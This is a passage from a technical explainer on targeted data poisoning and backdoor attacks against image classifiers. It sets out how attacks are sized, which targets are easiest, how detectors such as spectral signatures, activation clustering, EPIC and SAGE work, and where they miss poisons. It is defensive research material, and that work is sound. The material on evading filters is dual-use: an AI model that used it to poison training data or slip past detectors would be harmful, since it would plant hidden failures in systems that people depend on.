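Clean networks nearly always misclassify the car with an EPA of 0.0275, so an attacker needs hardly any poison to get the label those networks usually give it. These existing errors can't account for 71 successes, because the attacks aimed at nine different labels and each network gives the car only one.

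To compute EPA, a defender needs the target's true label and many training runs on data they already trust. The revised paper offers a substitute that doesn't need the label, which is the share of predictions that go to the class the networks choose most often. For the most stable fifth of test images, that class is the true one 99.55 per cent of the time. For the least stable fifth, which a defender would most want to identify, it is the true one only 46 per cent of the time, by the paper's own counts.

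EPA also gives a target one score whatever class the attacker wants. Poisoning distance takes the class into account. Let w be the parameters of a clean, finished model and gₜ, as in gradient matching, the target's gradient under the attacker's label yₚ. Then

    δ = the smallest η > 0 for which parameters w + η gₜ put xₜ in class yₚ

δ is how far the model's parameters have to move, in a single step, before the model gives the attacker's answer. To find δ, the computer tries a step of 1, doubles it until the prediction changes, and then narrows the interval containing δ until it is shorter than 0.0001. Calculating all nine distances for an image takes about 1.3 seconds. The calculation uses only the model and the target, so someone who has downloaded a model can do it without the training data. A real attack doesn't move the parameters in one straight step, so δ can only be a rough guide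 to how difficult the attack is.

The budget lower bound, τ, estimates how many poisons the attacker needs. It comes from Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at particular parameters w\*. Training can settle there only if the gradients of all the samples cancel out, so the poisons must cancel whatever change the clean samples call for. Consider only the last layer, and only whether a sample calls for its parameters to grow or shrink, which the product ⟨w\*, g⟩ measures. Lu and colleagues proved that no sample can call for growth of more than a fixed amount K, which depends only on the number of classes c. If the clean samples on average call for shrinking, it takes a minimum number of poisons to balance them:

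    τ = max( −⟨w*, g(C)⟩ / K,  0 ),   where K solves K·eᴷ = (c − 1)/e

Here g(C) is the average gradient of the clean samples at w\*, and τ is the number of poisons per clean sample. For ten classes, K is about 1.10. If the clean samples call for shrinking by 0.0055 on average, τ is 0.005, and an attacker facing 50,000 clean images needs at least 250 poisons to reach w\*. (Xu and colleagues print c − 1/e where the original has (c − 1)/e, apparently a slip, which would make τ about a third too low.)

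τ is the minimum amount of poison needed to reach one particular w\*, and Xu and colleagues use the parameters that the single step of length δ produces. An attacker may find other parameters that need less poison and also misclassify the target, so τ doesn't guarantee safety. Certified defences do guarantee a prediction against a stated number of poisons. *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) computes upper and lower bounds on robustness for a chosen test point, but only for linear classifiers and attackers who change labels.

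Using more than τ poisons doesn't guarantee success either. For the class that airplanes were hardest to turn into, τ averaged 0.24 per cent, or about 120 images, but attacks with 500 poisons succeeded only 57 per cent of the time.

### How good the predictions are

EPA separates extreme cases well. Gradient matching succeeded in 47.28 per cent of trials on the 50 airplanes that clean networks classified most stably, and in 93.83 per cent on the 50 they classified least stably.

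The gap between stable and unstable targets can nearly disappear when the attacker uses many poisons. With a poison budget of 1 per cent, or 500 images, attacks succeeded 96 per cent of the time on stable dog images and 99 per cent on unstable ones. With 50 poisons, the rates were 26 and 66 per cent. But in a test on ten stable and ten unstable images, attacks on the unstable ones succeeded 70 per cent of the time with 50 poisons, while attacks on the stable ones succeeded only 72.5 per cent of the time even with 2,500.

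A defender can't use the finished model's confidence to tell how easy an image is to poison. In a test that tried to make networks classify airplanes as birds, clean networks gave the correct label an average confidence of 99.85 per cent on a very stable group of images and 99.99 per cent on a less stable group. The attack succeeded on 47 per cent of the very stable group and 91 per cent of the less stable one.

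But these comparisons use the two ends of the scale, and most inputs fall in between. When Xu and colleagues drew targets at random, the correlation between EPA and success was only −0.144 for gradient matching, where −1 would be a perfect prediction and 0 no relation. A straight-line forecast from EPA would therefore explain about 2 per cent of the variation in success. The correlation was stronger for bullseye polytope, at −0.511. One likely reason for the weak gradient matching result is that clean networks classify most CIFAR-10 images stably, so a random sample contains few of the unstable images for which EPA is informative.

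Poisoning distance and the budget bound also gave mixed results. In the 2025 version, Xu and colleagues compared the easiest and hardest attacker's class for each of the ten kinds of target. Each measure ranked the two classes correctly for eight kinds of target and wrongly for two, and the differences between the two classes were usually small compared with the spread between individual images.

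The 2025 version reported that EPA worked on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, based on eight images from a single class. The revision reports that EPA and its label-free substitute are both much less predictive on that dataset. Xu and colleagues suspect that with so many similar classes, predictions during clean training fluctuate too much to be informative. This is a serious limitation for defenders, whose data will usually be more like Tiny ImageNet than CIFAR-10.

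There is some theoretical reason to expect unusual inputs to be easier targets, even if EPA is an unreliable way to find them. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most data-efficient learner needs n clean samples to get an input right, no defence can guarantee the right answer against more than roughly N/n poisons in a training set of N. With 50,000 samples, an input that takes 10 samples to learn could withstand about 5,000 poisons, and one that takes 1,000 could withstand about 50, give or take a constant factor. According to *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023), the conjecture has been proved for two special cases.

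### Which targets to test

Evaluations of an attack should report its success rate on the hardest targets. Gradient matching succeeds 94 per cent of the time on unstable airplane targets, which leaves little room to measure an improvement. An average over random targets has a milder form of the same problem, because many of those targets are easy. Results on the hardest targets also show what an attacker can do without a free choice of target. For example, a smuggler who needs a particular bag to pass can't swap it for one that is easier to misclassify.

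A defender has to worry about the easiest targets, because an attacker who can choose will pick those. These are also the right targets for testing a defence. Without a defence, the attack almost always works on them, so if it fails after the training data is cleaned, the defence is probably the reason.

Xu and colleagues suggest that defenders compute EPA for a list of critical inputs at each routine update. For the unstable inputs, defenders would then check poisoning distance and the budget bound, and perhaps require a person to confirm the model's predictions. This works only for inputs the defender has thought of and can label. Given the correlations above, a high EPA is not a reason to stop protecting an input.

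An easy target must still be one that the model gets right without the attack. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (Alparslan, 2026) studies models that predict the label of a table row from labelled rows supplied along with it, without any training on them. The attacker inserts copies of the target row with the wrong label. Alparslan first discarded every target that the model already got wrong, which left 1,307 of 1,480 for a model called TabICL. A single wrongly labelled copy then changed 53 per cent of TabICL's predictions, averaged over 30 datasets. As a control, Alparslan inserted the same copies with the correct label. These changed one prediction in the entire study, so the wrong label, rather than the presence of a copy, was responsible. An image experiment could include a similar control by training on poisons made for a different target.

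The study's results are also a reason to measure difficulty on the model the defender will use. The attack succeeded against CatBoost, a conventional model trained on the same poisoned rows, 52 per cent of the time, almost exactly as often as against TabICL. But the two models were vulnerable on largely different datasets, and the correlation between their vulnerability rankings was only 0.10.

### A checklist for the undefended rate

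- Random seeds: retrain several times on each poisoned set, but don't count retrainings as if they were new targets. Geiping and colleagues used ten targets with eight retrainings each. For one result of 32.5 per cent, they give a standard error of 12.3 percentage points, whereas 80 independent trials would have given 5.2. The Tiny ImageNet result in which bullseye polytope beat gradient matching by 44 to 32 per cent comes from 25 trials per attack, so the gap of 12 points has a standard error of about 14. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning language models, repeated an experiment with three data seeds and found standard deviations below 7 points.

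- Choice of target: state whether the targets were random, easy or hard, and use the same ones with and without the defence. The original tests of feature collision mostly turned airplanes into frogs. Schwarzschild and colleagues found 80 per cent success for that pair and 92 per cent for random pairs.

- Attacker knowledge: test an attacker who knows the victim's network and one who has to guess it. In the benchmark's transfer-learning test on CIFAR-10, bullseye polytope succeeded 85 per cent of the time with the known network and 8.5 per cent with unknown ones. The 79 per cent average for airplanes assumes an attacker who knows the clean data, the network design and the training procedure.

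- Budget: give the number of poisons, their share of the training set and the pixel limit. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the share at 1 per cent while they enlarged the training set from 500 to 50,000 images. Convex Polytope's success fell from 100 to 26 per cent, and the label-consistent backdoor's rose from 6 to 92 per cent. It also helps to ask what an attacker could plausibly supply. When they searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, no single source provided more than 14 of the first 100 results.

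- Training from scratch or fine-tuning: test the defence in the setting where the attack works. Bullseye polytope's 85 per cent is for a frozen feature extractor. When the victim trained from scratch, the same attack succeeded in about 2 per cent of trials.

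## How detectors search training data for poison

A typical detector gives every training sample a score and flags those at one end of the scale. The score depends on an assumption about how poisons differ from clean samples, and no single assumption holds for every attack described so far.

Detectors also differ in what the defender must supply. Han and colleagues group them by whether they rely on the labels of the whole training set, use only statistical patterns in the suspect data, or compare that data with samples known to be clean. The defender nearly always has to choose a setting too, such as how many samples to remove, without knowing how many are poisoned. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve earlier backdoor defences, all of which need clean data, a hand-set threshold or both.

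### Filters that rely on the labels

The simplest filter measures how far each sample lies from the centre of its class:

    distance of x  =  ‖f(x) − c‖,   where c is the average of f over all samples with x's label

The defender removes the samples furthest from the centre of their class, for example the furthest 1 per cent. The defender can measure distance between feature vectors or between raw pixel values, and the pixel version needs no network. The filter assumes that poisons lie further from the centre than clean samples do. With pixel values it does not work against clean-label poisons, because an ordinary photograph of a bird differs from the average bird photograph by far more than the barely visible change that makes a poison. In feature space, a collision poison has moved into another class, so the filter is more likely to catch it. In a small class, however, the poisons also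 pull the centre towards themselves, which reduces their distance from it.

The filter removes 1 per cent of the samples even when none are poisoned. If the sorted distances rise smoothly, with no gap before the removed samples, the filter has probably removed only the most unusual genuine images.

Deep k-NN, described by Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, also uses the labels of nearby samples. It finds each training sample's k nearest neighbours in feature space and removes the sample if its label differs from the most common label among them. In the toy example of feature collision, the filter with k = 1 removes the poison labelled "dog", which has features (2.97, 4), because the nearest sample is a fish at (4, 2). With k = 3 it still removes the poison, but it also removes three of the four clean images, because classes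 this small can't be relied on to contain two nearby neighbours with the right label.

If k is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons can't form a majority of any sample's k nearest neighbors. Since the defender doesn't know how many poisons there are, Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the size of the largest class. Their tests used 50 images per class and five poisons, so the recommended range was 50 to 100. With a smaller k, a tight group of poisons can outnumber the genuine samples around it. With a much larger k, a clean sample's neighbors come mostly from other classes, and test accuracy fell sharply once k passed four times the class size.

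A small target class causes a similar problem, because it has too few genuine samples to outvote the poisons. The defence weakened when the target's class had less than about 70 per cent as many images as the other classes. Copying images in the small classes until all classes were the same size restored the defence.

Deep k-NN relies on most labels being right and on the poisons' features still lying among those of the target's class. Whether the second condition holds depends on the feature extractor. Peri and colleagues trained theirs on clean images before adding any poison. Shafahi and colleagues found that training the extractor on the suspect data can undo the collision between poison and target features, and gradient-matching poisons don't gather around the target. The defender should not trust the list of flagged samples if it changes a lot as k grows or consists mostly of one small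 class.

### Detectors that first train on the suspect data

#### Training loss

Once the defender has trained a model on the suspect data, computing the loss on each sample takes very little extra computation. But the results are hard to interpret because poisoned samples can have either unusually high or unusually low loss. A wrongly labelled image tends to have a high loss because its label conflicts with the rest of the data. A visible patch is so easy to learn that the loss on stamped images falls unusually fast. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *META-SIFT*, describe a filter that flags the samples with the lowest loss during the first five passes through the data.

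Neither high nor low values of loss or confidence reliably identify gradient-matching poisons. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* that the poisons responsible for the attack could lie inside their own class, inside the target's class or on the boundary, depending on the stage of training. Dropping the samples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence removed a larger number of clean images and left many of these poisons in place. The defender has to choose which end of the scale to remove, a cut-off and a stage of training, and can't tell from the list of flagged samples whether those choices were right.

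#### Spectral signatures

A trigger shared by many poisons should shift all their feature vectors in roughly the same direction. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for that direction in each class separately:

    1. centre:   zᵢ = f(xᵢ) − (average of f over the class)
    2. find v, the direction of length 1 along which the zᵢ vary most
    3. score:    sᵢ = ⟨zᵢ, v⟩²
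    4. remove the 1.5 m samples with the highest scores

Here m is the defender's upper limit on the number of poisons in the class. The defender then trains a new model on the remaining data.

Suppose ten samples share a label, eight of them clean and two poisoned, and each has a feature vector of two numbers. The third column of the table gives the samples' scores. The last two columns are for a harder version, in which the poisons lie closer to the clean samples, at (4, 2) and (4, 4).

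| Sample | Features | Score | Score, poisons closer | Score after whitening, poisons closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (1, 2) | 4 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Clean | (1, 3) | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Clean | (1, 4) | 4 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Clean | (2, 1) | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Clean | (2, 5) | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Clean | (3, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Clean | (3, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Clean | (3, 4) | 0 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Poison | (7, 2) | 16 | 1 | 5.33 |
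| Poison | (7, 4) | 16 | 1 | 5.33 |

The average of the ten vectors is (3, 3). After centring, the variance is 4.6 horizontally and 1.4 vertically, so v is horizontal and each score is the squared horizontal distance from 3. With m = 2, the filter removes three samples: both poisons and one of the clean samples that score 4.

In the harder version, the average is (2.4, 3), and the variance is 1.24 horizontally and 1.4 vertically. The samples now vary most vertically, and the poisons are not unusual in that direction. The filter first removes the clean samples (2, 1) and (2, 5), then one of six samples tied at a score of 1, so it catches at most one poison. It fails because ordinary variation within the class is larger than the variation the poisons cause, even though both poisons are still further to the right than any clean sample.

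Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this can't happen. Let ε be the poisons' share of the class, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of the clean samples, and of the poisons, in any direction. The filter works if the squared distance between the average clean sample and the average poison is at least 6σ²/ε. This condition requires the two averages to be about 11σ apart when poisons make up 5 per cent of the class, and about 24σ apart when they make up 1 per cent. It is stricter than necessary. In the first version of the example, the filter worked at a squared distance of 25, although the condition requires 45.

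The 2018 experiments used far more poison than later attacks need. Tran and colleagues added 250 images with a small coloured mark to one CIFAR-10 label, equal to 5 per cent of that label's 5,000 clean images. The network then misclassified between 74 and nearly 100 per cent of marked test images, depending on the mark and the classes. The filter left between 0 and 57 of the 250 poisons, and a network retrained on the remaining data misclassified marked images little more often than a network trained on clean data. The filter didn't work on raw pixels because it relies on training to amplify the mark, which is enough by itself to predict the label.

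If the defender sets m = 250, the filter discards 375 images from each label, or 3,750 across CIFAR-10, and at most 250 of these are poisons. It discards just as many if the data is clean. As with distance to the centre, the warning sign is that there is no gap between the scores of the removed samples and those of the rest.

#### SPECTRE

In *SPECTRE*, Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) report worse results for the 2018 filter. They added 250 truck images, each with one altered pixel, to the "deer" class, and the attack still succeeded 88 per cent of the time after filtering and retraining. With 125 poisons, filtering raised the success rate from 63 to 83 per cent because it removed clean deer images instead of poisoned ones. The two papers used different marks and classes, and the number of missed poisons varied considerably in the 2018 tests. With this many poisons, the outcome therefore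 probably depends on the mark.

SPECTRE avoids the failure in the harder version of the example by whitening the feature vectors, or rescaling them so that clean samples vary equally in every direction. This requires the mean and variances of the clean samples alone. The defender can't compute these directly, so Hayase and colleagues use a robust estimator, whose result can't be shifted far by a small share of outliers. In the example, the clean samples have variances of 0.75 horizontally and 1.5 vertically. If the estimator recovers these values, the horizontal direction again has the greatest variation after whitening, and the poisons score 5.33 while no clean sample scores above 1.33, as the last column of the table shows.

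SPECTRE also replaces the single direction v with a weighted mixture of directions:

    score = h̃ᵀ Q h̃ / Tr(Q),   where Q = exp( α (Σ̃ − I) / (‖Σ̃‖ − 1) )

Here h̃ is a whitened feature vector, Σ̃ is the average of h̃h̃ᵀ over the whole class, and I is the identity matrix. With α = 0, every direction counts equally. As α grows, the score approaches the squared distance along the top direction alone, which the last column gives. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 throughout so the score can also detect poisons spread over several directions.

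The estimator needs many more samples than there are numbers in a feature vector, but the tests had only 5,000 samples per label and 4,096 numbers per vector. SPECTRE therefore first reduces the vectors to k dimensions. No fixed k worked in all the tests. With k = 20 it missed every poison in the worst case, and with k = 100 it missed 96 per cent. SPECTRE therefore tries many values of k. For each one, it removes the suspected samples, whitens the data using the remaining samples, and calculates the average score. It keeps the k with the highest average, and identifies the attacked label in the same way.

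The defender still has to give SPECTRE an upper limit on the number of poisons. SPECTRE also assumes that the clean members of a class form one roughly bell-shaped cloud in the chosen dimensions, which may not hold for a class whose members vary widely. If the highest average score is about the same for every label, the scores don't distinguish an attacked class from a clean one.

#### Activation clustering

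A network that puts a stamped stop sign and a real speed-limit sign in the same class uses different features for each. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, look for this difference in the last hidden layer. They train a network on the suspect data, collect the layer's feature vectors for each class and compress each vector to ten numbers. They then split each class's vectors into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm that groups vectors so that each is close to its cluster's average.

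k-means returns two clusters even if the class is clean, so the defender needs a second test to tell whether one of them is poison. The quickest is to compare sizes, since a cluster smaller than the largest share that an attacker could have poisoned is suspicious. Clean classes usually divided fairly evenly, and the most uneven split was 70 to 30. Another test uses the silhouette score, which is near 1 for well-separated clusters and near 0 for overlapping ones. Chen and colleagues suggest a threshold between 0.10 and 0.15, but their poisoned classes scored from 0.09 to 0.33 and their clean ones from 0.07 to 0.11, so the ranges overlap.

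Their most successful test was slower. They retrained the network without one cluster, then used the new network to classify that cluster. If most of the cluster landed in a class other than the one it was labelled with, they treated it as poison. This works for stop signs labelled as speed limits. But a clean-label poison resembles the class it is labelled with, so the new network will probably put it in that class and the test will miss it.

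The method assumes that poison forms the smaller of two natural groups in a class. Chen and colleagues poisoned between 10 and 33 per cent of a class, which is a large group. In the harder version of the ten-sample example, separating the poisons from the clean samples leaves a total squared distance of 20 from the cluster averages. Splitting the samples into an upper and a lower half, with one poison in each, leaves only 16. K-means favours the split with the smaller total, so it does not isolate the poisons. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that poisoned and clean features also separate poorly when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

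If activation clustering splits a class into two clusters of similar size with a low silhouette score, the class may be clean, or the method may have missed the poison. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) found that silhouette scores were indistinguishable for sets with and without backdoor samples. However, its backdoors were patterns that unpoisoned models already respond to, and activation clustering was not designed to detect those.

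#### EPIC

EPIC, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, compares the gradients that samples call for and flags samples that are alone. Gradients change during training, so EPIC repeats the search as it goes:

1. Train normally for a warm-up period.
2. In each class, choose a set of medoids, which are real samples that stand for those around them. The aim is to make the total distance from every sample's gradient to that of its nearest medoid as small as possible.
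3. Assign each sample to its nearest medoid.
4. Drop every medoid that has no sample but itself, train for a few more passes, and return to step 2.

Full gradients are too long to compare for every pair of samples, so EPIC compares only the gradients with respect to the last layer's input, which account for most of the variation in the full gradients.

Yang and colleagues assume that the gradients of effective poisons become isolated before the poisons change the model's answer on the target. They reason that each effective poison starts from a different base image, and that during training its gradient moves away from those of its own class and towards the target's. Because the starting points differ, the gradients follow different paths, and for a while each is far from both its own class and the other poisons. Clean samples, meanwhile, form larger groups as training goes on.

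The defender chooses the number of medoids, the length of the warm-up and the interval between searches. With more medoids, more samples end up alone, including genuine ones, so the warm-up has to be longer. Yang and colleagues used warm-ups of 10, 20 and 30 passes when medoids made up 10, 20 and 30 per cent of the data. In training runs of 200 passes, raising the share of medoids from 10 to 30 per cent lowered test accuracy from 92.5 to 87 per cent. Accuracy without the defence was 95 per cent. A defender can therefore tell from falling accuracy that EPIC is dropping too much, but has no similar sign that it is dropping too little, for instance because the poisons have formed a group.

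#### Meta-Sift

Zeng and colleagues, several of whom also designed the Narcissus attack, look for samples that are almost certainly clean, which is easier than finding all the poison. Pal and colleagues note that in a set of 45,000 clean samples and 5,000 poisoned ones, picking out a tenth of the clean samples takes far less precision than picking out a tenth of the poisoned ones.

Meta-Sift assumes that a model trained only on clean samples will do badly on poisons, so it looks for the split of the data that gives the highest loss on the part left out:

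    choose B to maximise   Σ ℓ(xᵢ, yᵢ; ŵ),   summed over the samples outside B

    where ŵ are the parameters that result from training on B alone

B must contain the same number of samples from each class. If the defender assumes that fewer than half of all samples are poisons, B must also contain at least half of the data. There are too many possible choices of B to try them all, so Meta-Sift gives each sample a weight between 0 and 1, which a small second network computes from the sample's loss, and alternates between updating that network and the classifier. It repeats this from several random starts, averages the weights over slightly altered copies of each image, and selects the samples with the highest weights in each class.

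The defender decides how many samples to select. A smaller selection is more likely to be free of poison. Many other defences need only a few hundred or a thousand clean samples, so a small selection is often enough for them, but it is rarely big enough to train the final model on.

The assumption is most convincing for poisons with wrong labels. It is also plausible for feature collision, because a clean network would tend to classify the poison as the target's class. It is weaker for any clean-label poison that an ordinary network classifies correctly, because the loss on that poison is low whether it is selected or left out. If the loss is no higher on the part left out than on the selected part, the selection may be no purer than a random draw.

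### Detectors that need samples known to be clean

Confusion training, which Xiangyu Qi and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a small set of clean samples. The defender gives these samples random labels, most of which are wrong, and trains a network on them together with the suspect data. The wrong labels disrupt the learning of ordinary features. Pictures of birds are labelled "bird" in the suspect data but often "truck" or "frog" in the clean set, so the network can't learn to recognise birds. The clean samples don't contain the trigger, so their labels don't disrupt the link between the trigger and the attacker's class. The network can therefore fit the labels of the poisons and few others. The defender flags the suspect samples whose given labels the network still predicts, and can repeat the process on these to narrow the list.

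The main setting is how much weight the mislabelled samples get. If it is too low, the network still learns ordinary features and the defender flags clean data, but if it is too high, the network may not learn the trigger either. The defender can check for the first problem by testing the confused network on clean samples with their true labels, where its accuracy should be little better than chance. The second problem is harder to notice because the defender flags very little when the network has learned nothing, which is also what happens when the data is clean.

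Any method of this kind depends on the clean set containing no poison. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that learns from 100 clean images to recognise unnatural high-frequency detail. It caught 99.95 per cent of visible-patch poisons, but only 3 per cent when one of the 100 images was a poison. A defender who draws 100 images at random from a dataset that is 1 per cent poison has a 63 per cent chance of drawing at least one poison.

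Having people check the images doesn't solve this. Zeng and colleagues had 48 professional data labellers inspect CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of which were poisons from one of 16 attacks. The labellers caught about 90 per cent of the poisons with wrong labels, but missed more than 86 per cent of those with altered images and correct labels. They also wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the clean images. CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and the study didn't test whether the changes are easier to see in larger ones. SAGE needs only a small verified set, but the set must include some confirmed poisons as well as clean samples.

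### Why a single target leaves less to find

Most of these detectors rely on poisons having something in common. Backdoor poisons share a trigger, which has to work on inputs the attacker hasn't seen, so the network must learn it as a general feature. This shifts every poison that contains the trigger in a similar direction in feature space. A targeted attack only has to change one prediction, so its poisons don't need a shared feature. In gradient matching, for example, each poison has its own base image and its own pattern of pixel changes.

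A spectral filter can detect poisons more easily when their feature vectors all move in the same direction. Suppose a class has 5,000 clean samples and 250 poisons, and each poison's feature vector has moved a distance d. If they all move in the same direction, they add roughly 0.045 d² to the variance in that direction. If they move in 250 unrelated directions, they add only about 0.0002 d² in each, which ordinary variation will easily hide. Whitening doesn't help much in that case because the poisons still have no shared direction to amplify.

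Hayase and colleagues added 500 poisoned images to one CIFAR-10 label. When all of them had the same altered pixel, the 2018 filter reduced the attack's success rate from 94 per cent to under 1 per cent. When half of the 500 had one altered pixel and half had another, so that they had less in common, the attack still succeeded 91 per cent of the time after filtering.

Tests that look for a trigger's effect on predictions are even less suited to targeted poisoning. In scaled prediction consistency, which Pal and colleagues build on, the defender multiplies an image's pixel values by 2, 3 and so on up to 12. Clean images usually change class as they become too bright, while images with a strong trigger stay in the attacker's class. A poison made for one target contains no trigger to keep the prediction fixed. Confusion training has the same problem, because the confused network has no link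 between a trigger and a label to learn.

Feature collision and bullseye polytope are partial exceptions because their poisons share a position near or around the target in feature space. Deep k-NN uses this to detect them when the feature extractor is frozen. But such an attack can work with only five poisons, which are too few to affect the variance of a large class.

EPIC looks for isolated poisons, so it doesn't need them to resemble one another. In the experiments behind it, Yang and colleagues took 500 gradient-matching poisons and searched for the smallest group that made the attack succeed by itself when the network was trained from scratch. That group contained about 8 per cent of the poisons, or 40 images, and without it the other 460 had no effect on the target. A detector could therefore remove 92 per cent of the poisons and leave the attack fully intact, so the number removed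 can be a misleading measure of how well it works.

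## Comparing detectors by what they remove and what they miss

An attack can still succeed after a detector removes most of the poisons, so evaluating a detector requires four numbers from the same experiment: how many poisons it removed, how many clean samples it removed, how often the attack succeeded after retraining on the remaining data, and how accurate the retrained model was. Many papers report only one or two of these, which isn't enough because a detector can do well on one by doing badly on another. For example, deleting the whole training set removes every poison but leaves no clean data to train on.

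### What a 90 per cent detection rate leaves behind

The filter in the earlier example, with a true positive rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent, removes 2,925 of the 50,000 samples. Of these, 450 are poisons and 2,475 are clean, so 50 of the 500 poisons remain.

The number of removed samples is a very poor guide to the number of poisons. With 50 poisons in the set instead of 500, the same filter would remove about 2,540 samples, and with none it would remove 2,500. The false positive rate largely determines the total because clean samples far outnumber poisons. With 500 poisons, that rate would have to be about 0.9 per cent for half of the removed samples to be poisons.

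*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests a filter that cleans collections of images paired with text, mainly by looking for pairs whose images and texts have different neighbours. On collections without any poison, the filter still removed between 5 and 10 per cent of the data when the pairs came from a single source, and 20 per cent when they came from several.

Against 19 attacks, the filter removed an average of 98.4 per cent of the poisons and 5.4 per cent of the clean pairs. After filtering, 13 of the attacks succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time. In another case, the filter removed 91 per cent of the poisons, but the attack's success rate went from 93.1 to 94.0 per cent. To find out why, Li and colleagues, who knew which pairs were poisons, deleted only the poisons that the filter had found. The remaining 9 per cent were enough for the attack to succeed 79 per cent of the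 time. When they deleted all the poisons, it succeeded 1.55 per cent of the time.

They also tested whether removing data weakens an attack regardless of which data is removed. For one backdoor, they deleted as many pairs at random as the filter had removed. The attack then succeeded 88.8 per cent of the time, compared with 88.7 per cent with nothing removed and 4.2 per cent after filtering, so in that case the filter's effect came from which pairs it removed.

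Filtering can lower accuracy even when it removes no clean samples, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret. In two of the attacks, accuracy fell from about 90 to 70 per cent when Li and colleagues kept every clean pair and deleted only poisons. The model had apparently learned something useful from the poisons too.

### How SAGE uses 22 verified samples

SAGE starts from a few samples that somebody has examined and confirmed as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10, Han and colleagues used 20 clean images, two from each class, and two poisons, all from the suspect training set itself. A classifier trained on 22 images would simply memorise them, so SAGE compares the other images with them instead:

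1. Train a feature extractor on a separate public collection, CIFAR-100. In each round the network sees the labels of some images and has to predict the labels of others from their similarity to these. This pushes images with the same label close together in feature space.
2. Freeze the extractor and compute the feature vectors of the verified images and of all the others.
3. Score every unverified image x, and remove it if the score is at least 0.5:

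        score(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τ sⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(τ sⱼ),   summed over the verified images

Here sⱼ is the cosine similarity between the feature vectors of x and verified image j, and gⱼ is 1 if that image is a poison and 0 if it is clean. The score is therefore the share of poisons among the verified images, with more weight on those that resemble x. Training also sets τ, which controls how strongly the weights depend on resemblance.

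Suppose x is equally similar to all 20 clean images and more similar, by the same amount, to both poisons. Its score reaches 0.5 when two poisons weigh as much as 20 clean images, which requires a gap in similarity of ln(10)/τ. For the extractor they chose, Han and colleagues give τ as about 13, so the gap is 0.18. (Another of their tables gives 3.5 for what seems to be the same setting, and the gap would then be 0.65.)

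The hardest comparison is within a single class. The two verified poisons and two of the verified clean images all come from the attacker's class. If that class is "frog", a poisoned frog has to resemble two other poisoned frogs more than two clean ones. It isn't obvious why an extractor trained to group pictures by subject would separate them, and there is little reason to expect gradient-matching poisons in particular to share a feature. The results suggest that they do, at least in this extractor.

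### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Han and colleagues ran each targeted attack 20 times with 500 poisons, at pixel limits of 8, 16 and 22. The table shows average counts over the 20 runs for gradient matching at a pixel limit of 16, against a network trained from scratch.

| Defence | Poisons removed (of 500) | Clean images removed | Attack success, % | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95 | 94.9 |
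| SAGE | 480 | 417 | 5 | 89.9 |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 186 | 10 | 90.1 |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 949 | 40 | 89.5 |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,115 | 5 | 87.9 |
| Confusion training | not reported | not reported | 15 | 90.5 |

The attack success rate was the same after filtering with SAGE or EPIC, but SAGE removed about 897 images in total and EPIC removed about 20,174, or 40 per cent of the training set. EPIC removed only 60 poisoned images, while deleting the same number of images at random would have removed about 200.

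EPIC may have stopped the attack by removing the 60 poisons that mattered most. Its designers had found that about 40 of 500 gradient-matching poisons could carry the whole attack, and they built EPIC to drop those. Another possibility is that the attack fails whenever 40 per cent of the data is missing. A run with 20,174 randomly deleted images would help distinguish these explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

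The accuracy column shows an oddly large drop of almost five points after Deep k-NN removed 225 of 50,000 images. In Jordan's 60,000 training runs on CIFAR-10, changing the random seed moved accuracy by about 0.15 points, and removing half a per cent of the images should not matter much more. Something else probably differed between the defended and undefended runs, and it may also have weakened the attack. That would help to explain why the success rate fell from 95 to 10 per cent after Deep k-NN had removed only 39 poisons. A fairer baseline would be an undefended model with about the same accuracy as the defended ones.

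Meta-Sift was designed to pick out a small clean subset, but Han and colleagues used its ranking in reverse, to discard the 1,000 lowest-ranked images. Its row is therefore not a fair test of its original purpose.

With 20 runs, a success rate of 5 per cent means one success. SAGE beats Deep k-NN in the table by only one run, and even 0 successes in 20 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14 per cent.

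SAGE's most convincing result is against bullseye polytope in transfer learning. At all three pixel limits, the attack succeeded in at least 19 of 20 runs without a defence and in none after SAGE. SAGE found at least 495 of the 500 poisons on average, removed fewer than 400 clean images, and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Feature collision's success rate also fell to zero, but it was only 15 to 35 per cent without a defence.

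In these transfer-learning tests, EPIC discarded about 9,200 images, and accuracy was the same as without a defence. The extractor had learned its features in earlier training, so the last layer didn't need the discarded images. A defender can discard more clean samples without losing accuracy when the model has less left to learn from them.

### Where SAGE does less well

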